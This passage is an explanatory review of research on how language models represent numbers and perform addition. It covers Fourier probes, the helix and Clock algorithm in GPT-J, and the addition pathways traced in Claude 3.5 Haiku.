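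Their attempt to read the whole number from one large circle failed, with less than 1% accuracy. On a circle with 2,000 positions, neighbours are only 0.18 degrees apart. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, succeeded by using many waves at once. Their probe reduces the embedding to 100 values and compares these with a pattern for each number from 0 to 999, built from sines and cosines of that number. It can identify a number missing from its training data, such as 42, because it learns from other numbers how each wave appears in the embeddings and can then calculate the pattern for 42.

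This probe read held-out numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. It did better than probes that assumed a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so it wasn't producing the numbers from its own structure.

In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Fu and colleagues found that the remainder mod 7 could be read only at chance accuracy in a Llama model of the same size. These findings are compatible because working out the remainder from the exact value takes a further step, and a network would need spare layers to do it.

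Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether the numbers the probe misreads cause wrong answers. Their addition test for this Llama model used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number in it. Sums that include a 4 make up 0.4% of such a test but account for 4.6% of the model's errors. In subtraction, the misread numbers appear in about 0.6% of problems and 0.4% of errors, so they don't seem to cause extra errors there. The team then adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on problems involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. They call the scale of this experiment anecdotal.

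OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings are much less regular and the wave probe does poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Evidently a model can add well without clean waves in its embeddings, though it may build the waves in a later layer.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) looked at later layers in a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They put numbers into ordinary sentences, for example about recipes or medicine, and probed six models layer by layer. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and the poor results came mainly from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on most of the others. In another experiment, they took problems that a model had got wrong and mixed a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer into the model's activations. This corrected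 up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The result shows that later layers can use numbers in this form, but because the vector already contained the answer, it doesn't show that imprecise waves caused the original errors.

### What else can make a probe succeed?

A probe may predict a property accurately by using a different one. For example, a parity probe could succeed because the embedding encodes the number's last digit, even if the embedding has no separate feature for parity.

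In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B as the models added or multiplied two-digit numbers. They probed for 108 quantities, such as digits and carries, at the equals sign. The quantity was readable in 89% of the combinations of model, layer and quantity. But many of these quantities are related by arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for one may be picking up the other.

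They therefore removed the directions belonging to related quantities and checked again for a geometric pattern such as a helix. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the pattern did not increase, and they conclude that the pattern was borrowed from a related quantity. Some of these results were inevitable. For example, each last digit's average activation is a mixture of the averages for the products that end in it. The model may still use borrowed patterns, since interventions on them changed the output about as often as interventions on the rest.

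Models also differ in how much their answers depend on periodic features. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found that the directions most closely aligned with Fourier waves accounted for 84% of the effect of their interventions in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers digit by digit.

### What the training text contributes

If number frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, the readable remainders must need something more. To find out what, Fu and colleagues retrained their 300-million-parameter Transformer on altered versions of its training text. Some versions limit how much text the model can process at once, and others replace only the numbers.

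| Version of the training text | Kappa for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together (Isolate-8) | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together (Isolate-2) | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time (Isolate-1) | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents (Swap Numbers) | 28.8 |
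| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies preserved (Unigram Replace) | near 0 |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 were almost the same in every version. In Unigram Replace, the model could learn only how common each number is, and it produced the spikes but no readable remainders, as in the LSTM.

Swap Numbers preserves the way numbers follow one another, as in a list or a range, but breaks their connection with the surrounding words. Its score of 28.8% is therefore roughly what a model can learn from number sequences alone. In Isolate-1, the model sees a number with its surrounding words but never with a second number, and it still scores 45.0%. So both sources help, and the words seem to help more. The comparison is imperfect because hiding other numbers also shortens the text the model can see, which itself lowers the score.

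Even a window of two tokens gives 40.6%, so the token next to a number must often carry information about its last digit. English ordinals may be one reason, since "st" follows 21, 31 and 41, and "nd" follows 22, 32 and 42.

It is less obvious why such hints should lead to circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces circular arrangements to a symmetry in how often words occur together. If how often two months appear together depends only on how many months lie between them, then January and March appear together as often as June and August, and a table of these counts stays the same when every month moves forward by one. The main patterns in any table with this symmetry are sines and cosines, and a method that compresses the table into short vectors will tend to keep them. Last digits could work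 the same way if numbers that end alike occur in similar surroundings.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model and the Unigram Replace model to add six- and nine-digit numbers, and the original model learned much faster. Its readable remainders may be the reason, but the Unigram Replace model also couldn't have learned magnitudes or anything else about numbers from context.

### Architecture and optimizer

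The network's design and its optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, also affect how well remainders can be read from the embeddings. Fu and colleagues compared the standard optimizer AdamW with the newer Muon. For the last digit, the Transformer reached a kappa of 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with AdamW, and Gated DeltaNet reached 77.8% with Muon and 69.7% with AdamW. Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW, at 80.1% against 76.7%. All these scores are far above the LSTM's.

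An LSTM with four layers did no better than the one with twelve, so depth does not explain the LSTM's failure. Adding residual connections raised kappa from chance to 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit. These connections let each layer add to a running vector instead of replacing it, as in a Transformer's residual stream. GloVe-style methods fall in between. Word2vec, which learns a word's vector by predicting its neighbours, reached 29.3% for the last digit on the same text.

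### Learning remainders from addition

Models can also learn readable remainders without training on text. Fu and colleagues also trained 300-million-parameter Transformers from random weights on only addition, and the outcome depended on whether a number was one token or several.

With numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, all the runs ended with sharp spikes in their spectra, and probes read the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits, where each number and each sum is a single token, the spectra varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. One of the two single-token runs under AdamW still eventually learned to add pairs it had not seen, so a network can learn addition without having readable remainders in its embeddings. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL developed no strong short waves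 when trained from scratch on single-token sums.

The reason they give is that longer sums force the network to work with remainders. Take 123,700 + 456,800 = 580,500. The last tokens of the two numbers are 700 and 800, which add up to 1,500, but the model must write 500 and carry 1. In general,

output token = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000

These models also use the same table to read tokens and to score the next one, so learning to produce the right output token directly shapes the number embeddings. Single-token sums never wrap around, so the task doesn't favour one period over another. As a check, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Remainders became readable when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit tokens, but not when it gave most six-digit numbers a single token.

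They also changed the base in which the numbers were written. After training on six-digit addition, these remainders were readable:

| Base | Readable remainders |
|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 2 and 5 share no factor, a network can split the addition of last digits into two smaller problems, one mod 2 and one mod 5. In base 15 the smaller problems are mod 3 and mod 5. Base 16 allows no such split, because the only prime factor of 16 is 2. This explains why the network gains less from small circles in base 16, but not why even a number's parity was unreadable, since the last digit still determines it.

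The base-15 result shows that a network can learn remainders mod 3 when they help with its task. They don't help with base-10 addition, so the mod 3 remainders that can be read from Llama 3 8B and Mamba 2.8B probably have another source. Hours, minutes, months and degrees all come in cycles whose lengths are multiples of 3, and text about them may be enough for a model to learn these remainders. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

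## What is the number helix, and how could it produce a sum?

If a network stores remainders as positions on circles, it can add them by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. In their example, a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours. Each hour on a clock face is 30°, so the meeting starts at 300° and lasts 90°. The sum is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, so the meeting ends at 1.

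### The Clock in small networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already described the method in networks trained only on remainder arithmetic. Their main example is a single-layer Transformer that takes two numbers between 0 and 112 and outputs their sum mod 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get the others right too.

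Its embeddings place each number on five circles. The number n sits at an angle of k × n × 360/113 degrees, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the circle. Because 113 is prime, each circle has a separate place for every number, in a different order each time. If a has the angle α on some circle and b has the angle β, the attention heads and the MLP compute the point for the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

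sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The output weights then compare this point with the point for each candidate answer c, and add up the results over the five circles:

logit of c ≈ Σ w × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where w is the weight of each circle. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. With equal weights of 1 the total is 5. For an answer that is too high or too low by one, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2. A single circle could not separate the candidates so clearly, because on each circle some wrong answer lies only 3.2° from the right one and scores 0.998.

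Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five waves from the logits made the network perform worse, while keeping only those five made it perform slightly better.

Zhong and colleagues found that some similar networks use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the average falls in. It needs only an absolute value instead of the Clock's multiplication, but it fails when the two points lie opposite each other, because their average is then the centre of the circle.

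### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in language models trained on general text. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction such as "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three did worse on larger numbers. Most of their analysis is of GPT-J, because its MLPs are simple enough to study neuron by neuron.

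Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's number vectors. The period-2 spike disappears if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360, so they treat the spectrum as preliminary and rely on later tests.

They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, the position along the top direction increases almost linearly with the number. At 100 it jumps, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. Subhash Kantamneni writes in a blog post about the work that it isn't clear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone, which is a reason to expect a linear part as well as circles.

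They combine the two parts in one formula:

h(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the residual stream at the position of the number a, in some layer. B(a) is a list of nine values, namely the number itself and its coordinates on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 17 the list is

[17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88]

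C is a matrix with nine columns, and each column is a direction in the residual stream. In the formula, the vector for 17 is the sum of 17 steps along the first direction, −1 along the second, and so on. With only one circle, the numbers would go round the circle as they climb along the line, forming a helix, like a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles sharing one line a generalized helix, or just a helix.

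The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from the spikes. The period 100 was chosen partly because waves near that length were strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10, so it is to some extent an assumption.

To fit the helix at a given layer, they first reduce the vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA. They then use linear regression to find the coefficients that best reproduce the reduced vectors from B(a), and convert these coefficients back to the full 4,096 dimensions. They repeat the fit with fewer circles, trying every combination of the four periods, to see how many are needed.

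The vector at the first number can't depend on the second number, which comes later in the prompt, so each layer supplies only 100 different vectors. A formula with nine coefficients per dimension might fit some of their variation by chance. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for this in several ways. They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, with much the same results. When they fitted it to the numbers in shuffled order, the resulting vectors had no useful effect on the model's answers. They also fitted a period-100 circle without any of the numbers ending in 3. The omitted numbers still fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

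### Does the model use the helix?

A good fit only means that the vectors lie close to a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in vectors computed from the formula and measured how far the logit of the matching answer rose. They compared the helix with four alternatives:

- **Full:** the real saved vector.
- **PCA:** the real vector, reduced to the nine directions of greatest variation.
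- **Circles:** the same formula without the straight line.
- **Polynomial:** a formula built from a, a², a³ and so on up to a⁹.

They did this for addition and five other tasks. The table shows how much the real vector raised the logit on average, at the layer where that rise was largest. It also gives the largest rise for each substitute as a percentage of the real vector's rise. A figure above 100% means the substitute raised the logit more than the real vector did.

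| Task | Full (rise in logit) | PCA | Helix | Circles | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| If x − a = 0, what is x? | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

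For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real vector, against 74% for PCA. PCA is a demanding comparison because it keeps as much of the real vectors' variation as any nine directions can. The helix does better with the same number of directions, so it probably captures the part of the variation that matters for addition. Ablation supports this, since removing the helix's few directions from the stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

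The circles carry a good deal of information about magnitude even without the line, so the fact that they alone do nearly as well as the helix doesn't show that magnitude hardly matters. A circle of period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, and its sine is positive for numbers below 50 and negative for those above. In the fitted helix, the direction for this sine also overlaps with the direction for the line.

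Subtraction resembles addition, but on three of the tasks the helix does worse than PCA, so the number vectors must contain something useful that the formula leaves out. In the division task, the polynomial does as well as the helix although it has no waves. That makes sense if the task depends mostly on magnitude, since numbers such as 35 and 36 give the same result despite different remainders. In the equation task, the model only has to repeat a, and the helix has about two thirds of the full effect. Perhaps the vector also contains information about which token the number was, in a form unrelated to its value.

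The task a mod 2 is the only one whose answer is a remainder, and the circles do best on it. GPT-J answered 96% of these questions correctly. Every method raises the logit only slightly, presumably because 0 and 1 are the only sensible answers and both start with high logits. Still, the result is evidence that GPT-J uses periodic features when asked whether a number is odd, at least for numbers below 100.

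Helices and circles also beat PCA and the polynomial in most of the addition tests on Pythia and Llama. In GPT-J, the fitted vectors worked much better after the first layer than at the raw embeddings, so the first layer seems to help build the helix.

### Adding 36 and 59 by angles

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles on each circle separately. For 36 + 59 this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Remainder of the answer |
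|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The period-100 circle gives 95, but two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198, so the circle's reading also fits 195. The straight part gives a rough magnitude, which is enough to rule out 195. The smaller circles reduce errors from noise on the large one. If noise shifted the large circle's angle from 342° to 340°, that circle alone would point slightly closer to 94 than to 95, but the period-10 circle would still clearly give a last digit of 5.

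The straight part is easy to add, because attention heads can bring both numbers' vectors into the same residual stream, where their positions along the line add up. This does not work for angles. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). Adding these points gives (0, −1.18), which lies in the direction of 270°, halfway between the two angles instead of at their sum. The formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give the right point:

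cos = (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) ≈ −1

sin = (−0.59 × 0.81) + (−0.81 × −0.59) = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, which represents 5. To reach it, the model has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, or do something equivalent. The Pizza algorithm starts from the direction halfway between the two numbers, here 270°, and doubles the angle to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°.

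### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last position, at the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

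The main evidence for the third stage comes from patching the last position. At some layers, a vector computed from the helix formula for a + b, which has nine terms, restored the answer better than PCA did with 27 directions.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching 20 of them gave 84% of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by what they write into the residual stream. Eleven write the helices for a and b, which later MLPs use. Five write the helix for a + b, which goes straight to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, write a mixture. When the researchers replaced each head's output with a fitted helix of the matching kind, they kept nearly 80% of the effect of the real outputs. By this account, at most four of these heads, the mixed ones, help to compute the sum.

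The MLPs matter more. Patching 11 of the 28, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, gave 95% of the effect of patching all of them. To find out which of these build the helix for the sum and which read it, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of each MLP's effect goes directly to the logits and how much passes through later layers. From layer 14 to layer 18, the outputs look increasingly like a helix for a + b, and most of their effect passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, the outputs fit the helix less well, and more of their effect is direct.

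They then went down to single neurons. With the 4,587 most important neurons active, about 1% of the total, and all others fixed at their average values, GPT-J still solved 80% of the test prompts. For each of these neurons, they fitted a formula to the value that enters its nonlinear function:

value = Σ over t of [ c × t + Σ over T of c_T × cos(2π(t − d_T)/T) ]

Here t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The constants c, c_T and d_T are different for each t, so each neuron has 27 of them. Replacing the neurons' real values with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of their performance. In layers 14 to 18 the fits depend mainly on the terms in a and b, and in later layers mainly on the terms in a + b, as expected from the four stages.

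The last stage may also explain GPT-J's errors. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model builds the helix for the sum correctly but misreads it. The final logits usually have a strong wave of period 10, which also raises the logits for the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. The logits also tend to slope downwards as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. A failure to carry would also make the answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and such sums were no more common among these errors than among the other errors.

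### Why a straight line would be too noisy

Adding magnitudes along the straight part of the helix, without the circles, is simple, but it does not account for GPT-J's accuracy at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, and the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). They then added the positions of two numbers along the line and checked which number's position was closest to the total. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

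A rough calculation shows why even such a good fit is too imprecise for exact addition. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29. If 0.3% of the variance is noise, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6, or about 2.2 for the sum of two numbers. The sum is exactly right only if the error stays below 0.5, which happens about 18% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. If the model also gets the right last digit from a circle, the error only has to stay below 5, which happens about 97% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the circles to decimal digits, which people prefer to slide rules for the same reason.

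*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) found a similar lack of precision in other models. The researchers gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to read the logarithm of each number from the residual stream. The readings correlated very closely with the true values in every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the number. For a number near 5,000, even a reading within 1% can be off by 50, which is too imprecise to determine the last digit. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did no better, so the linearity of the probes doesn't seem to be the problem.

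The models do use this rough value. Zhu and colleagues took the direction the probe had found for the answer and pushed Mistral's activations along it in layers 14 to 19 while the model added four-digit numbers. The answer became larger in up to 73% of cases. For example, the model answered 2936 + 3519 with 12515 instead of 6455. Making an answer larger doesn't require precise control over it, so this is evidence about magnitude and not about digits.

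Probes predict digits better when they place them around a circle than along a line. Sun and colleagues tried to predict the first digit of the answer to a three-digit sum from a model's activations. A probe that placed the ten digits along a line failed in every layer, but a circular probe did as well as a small neural network despite having far fewer parameters.

*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) tests whether the combination of line and circles is useful by pretraining small language models with a built-in preference for helical number vectors. When arithmetic made up 2% of the training text, this preference raised accuracy on unseen problems by 48 to 53 percentage points, averaged over the course of training, in models of 53 million to 505 million parameters. The largest model scored about 78% with the preference and 24% without it. These results suggest that a helix makes arithmetic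 easier to learn, but they don't show how often models develop one without the built-in preference.

### How do two helices become one?

Kantamneni and Tegmark have evidence of what goes into the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not of how these MLPs turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model uses the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate that computation.

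Nanda and colleagues described the features that enter and leave the MLP in their much smaller network, but they also did not isolate how it turns one into the other, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Yip and colleagues explain this step for networks that use the Pizza algorithm, where the MLP has to double an angle. They show that it does so by approximating an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to a wave with the doubled angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark have no comparable explanation for GPT-J.

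Later work casts doubt on the Clock even in small networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks on addition mod 59, including the two designs that had supposedly produced Clocks and Pizzas. The two designs learned nearly the same representation. In the first layer, the value entering each neuron was roughly a wave in a plus a wave in b, and together these values formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They studied only remainder arithmetic in small networks, so their conclusion may not hold for language models.

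However, the neurons in GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 have a similar form, since their fits consist mainly of waves in a and waves in b. Both algorithms could start from such values, and both end with a circle for a + b, so we can't tell from the fits whether GPT-J uses a Clock, a Pizza or something else. In a Pizza, the circle for the sum shrinks when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. To test for this in GPT-J, one could check whether the period-10 circle at the equals sign is smaller for sums like 36 + 51, whose last digits differ by 5, than for sums like 36 + 56.

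The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition. Its vectors for a and b fit a helix well, but at the last position the helix for a + b explains much less than in GPT-J or Pythia. Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separately computed values. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may be the reason, because gated MLPs might allow other methods of addition. But the Clock also needs multiplication, so gated MLPs could just as well make it easier to build. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study Llama's neurons, though *Arithmetic in the Wild* has since identified 28 that compute the sum separately for each period.

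## What do the parallel addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku compute?

Kantamneni and Tegmark guessed how GPT-J represents numbers and then tested the guess. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead studied addition by tracing which internal features led to the answer on a single prompt, without deciding in advance what those features should look like. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of tasks.

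Both papers study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model released in October 2024. The model answers two-digit addition prompts correctly in a single forward pass. In the papers' main example, 36 + 59, it computes the sum's approximate size and last digit along separate paths, then combines them near the end to get 95.

### Tracing one sum

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that replaces the MLPs and learns to reproduce their outputs with only a few of its features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.

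An attribution graph links these features on one prompt. The researchers run the original model, hold its attention weights fixed, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. They also fix the factors that rescale the stream between layers. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

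The graph's nodes are the active features, the tokens, the corrections and the candidate answers, and its arrows are the contributions between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes that influence the answer least, usually about 90% of all nodes. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### Operand plots

There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run them all and show a feature's activity in an operand plot. This is a 100 by 100 grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The shading of each cell shows how active the feature is at the equals sign of that sum. For addition, this is a better way to label a feature than the usual method of reading passages in which it is active and guessing what they have in common.

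The table shows the pattern that an exact feature of each kind would make. An underscore stands for any digit, and ~ means "approximately".

| Feature | Active when | Pattern in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| add _9 | the second number ends in 9 | ten parallel stripes |
| _6 + _9 | the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | a grid of 100 separate points |
| ~36 + ~60 | the numbers are near 36 and 60 | one patch |
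| sum ~92 | the sum is near 92 | one broad diagonal band |
| sum = _5 | the sum ends in 5 | thin diagonal lines, 10 apart |
| sum = _95 | the sum is 95 or 195 | two thin diagonal lines |

Using operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabeled several features. From text alone, they had labeled a _6 + _9 feature "sum = _5" because the next number tended to end in 5. The two kinds of feature look quite different in the plots, since 7 + 8 also ends in 5 but activates only a "sum = _5" feature.

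### From 36 and 59 to 95

The prompt is "calc: 36+59=". The "calc:" prefix helps a smaller 18-layer research model that the team also studied, but Claude 3.5 Haiku does not need it.

Features at the two numbers represent each number's last digit, exact value and approximate size. The last-digit feature for 36 also fires on the words "six" and "June". Three main paths lead from these features to the answer.

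The most exact pathway uses only the last digits. The features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a _6 + _9 feature, which activates "sum = _5". Ameisen and colleagues call the _6 + _9 feature a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

A second path has low precision. A feature for "add something near 57" helps activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates "sum near 92". The third path has moderate precision and also contributes to the estimate of the sum's size. The fuller diagram in *Circuit Tracing* shows all three paths, but popular accounts usually describe two, one rough and one exact, and Lindsey and colleagues also describe the example mainly in these terms. Features within a path also differ in precision.

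The paths meet near the end, where "sum near 92" and "sum = _5" together activate "sum = _95", and the model answers 95. As with the errors that are multiples of ten, an exact last digit makes up for a rough estimate. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away.

This method needs no separate step for carrying because its estimate of the whole sum already includes whatever the last digits add to it. Someone adding on paper, by contrast, has to notice that 6 + 9 exceeds 9 before writing the tens digit.

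### Why a lookup step has to come first

It would seem simpler for the last digits to activate "sum = _5" directly, without a separate feature for 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues show that a single step cannot do this. A neuron or transcoder feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If its inputs carry information about each number separately, the total has the form

input(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

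where u(a) is everything the first number contributes, v(b) is everything the second contributes, and c is a constant.

Take a feature that should fire whenever the sum is 5, so it must fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Adding up the two inputs gives

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c

Regrouping the same terms gives input(1, 3) + input(2, 4). If input(1, 4) and input(2, 3) both exceed the threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold, so at least one of the regrouped inputs must also exceed the threshold. The feature would then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The four sums lie at the corners of a rectangle in the operand plot, and Ameisen and colleagues call this rule the parallelogram constraint.

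A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. Suppose u(a) is 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, v(b) is 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, c is 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature then fires for 36 + 59 and 16 + 9. It also fires for 36 + 9 and 16 + 59, as the constraint allows, and all four sums end in 5. Ten pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, counting 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 separately. In the next step, a "sum = _5" feature only has to fire when any of the ten matching lookup features is active.

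The Clock algorithm faces the same problem, since adding the points for two numbers does not give the point for their sum.

The proof assumes that attention heads bring the two numbers to the equals sign in the same way for every sum. It also doesn't cover gated neurons like those in Llama, which can respond to a combination in one step. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the real features may be less tidy than in the proof. Lindsey and colleagues describe a _6 + _9 feature that responds to the two digits in either order. Under the proof's constraint, it would also have to fire for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless an earlier step had already combined the digits.

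The lookup step also occurs in sums other than 36 + 59. Some of the weights between transcoder features are the same on every prompt, so the researchers could examine connections without choosing a sum. Most of these weights are hard to interpret, partly because many link features that are never active together. But when the researchers kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for "ends in 5" receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Lookup features also directly raise the logits of answers with the matching last digit. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

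### Suppressing parts of the pathways

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so it has to be checked against the original model. To do this, Ameisen and colleagues set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value, with the attention weights still fixed.

| Suppressed features | Answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | 91 |
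| the lookup features for _6 + _9 | spread over a range of about 5 |
| "sum = _95" | spread over a wider range |

Suppressing either last digit also weakened the lookup features for _6 + _9 and the features for "sum = _5" and "sum = _95". It left "sum near 92" mostly intact, and both wrong answers were still in the nineties. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size instead weakened the estimate of the sum and left the last-digit path largely unaffected.

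Part of this agreement is automatic because, with the attention weights fixed, a feature's direct effect on another follows from the weights used to build the graph. The later effects, especially the changes in the answer, are better evidence because they could have turned out differently.

The answer 98 looks like the result of adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such explanations "with a grain of salt". The experiment is good evidence that the last-digit path controls the last digit of the answer, but it doesn't explain which digit the model gives when one of the two input digits is suppressed.

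The spread of about 5 also suggests that, without the lookup features for the last digit, the rest of the model can still estimate the sum closely enough that the exact last digit would determine the answer.

### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found many places in ordinary text where the _6 + _9 feature was active but there was no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One measurement began at 6 minutes past the hour, so it would end at about 45 minutes past. Another was a business table in which costs rose by roughly $9,000 a row. There, $35,820 followed $26,880, which in thousands matches 26 + 9 = 35.

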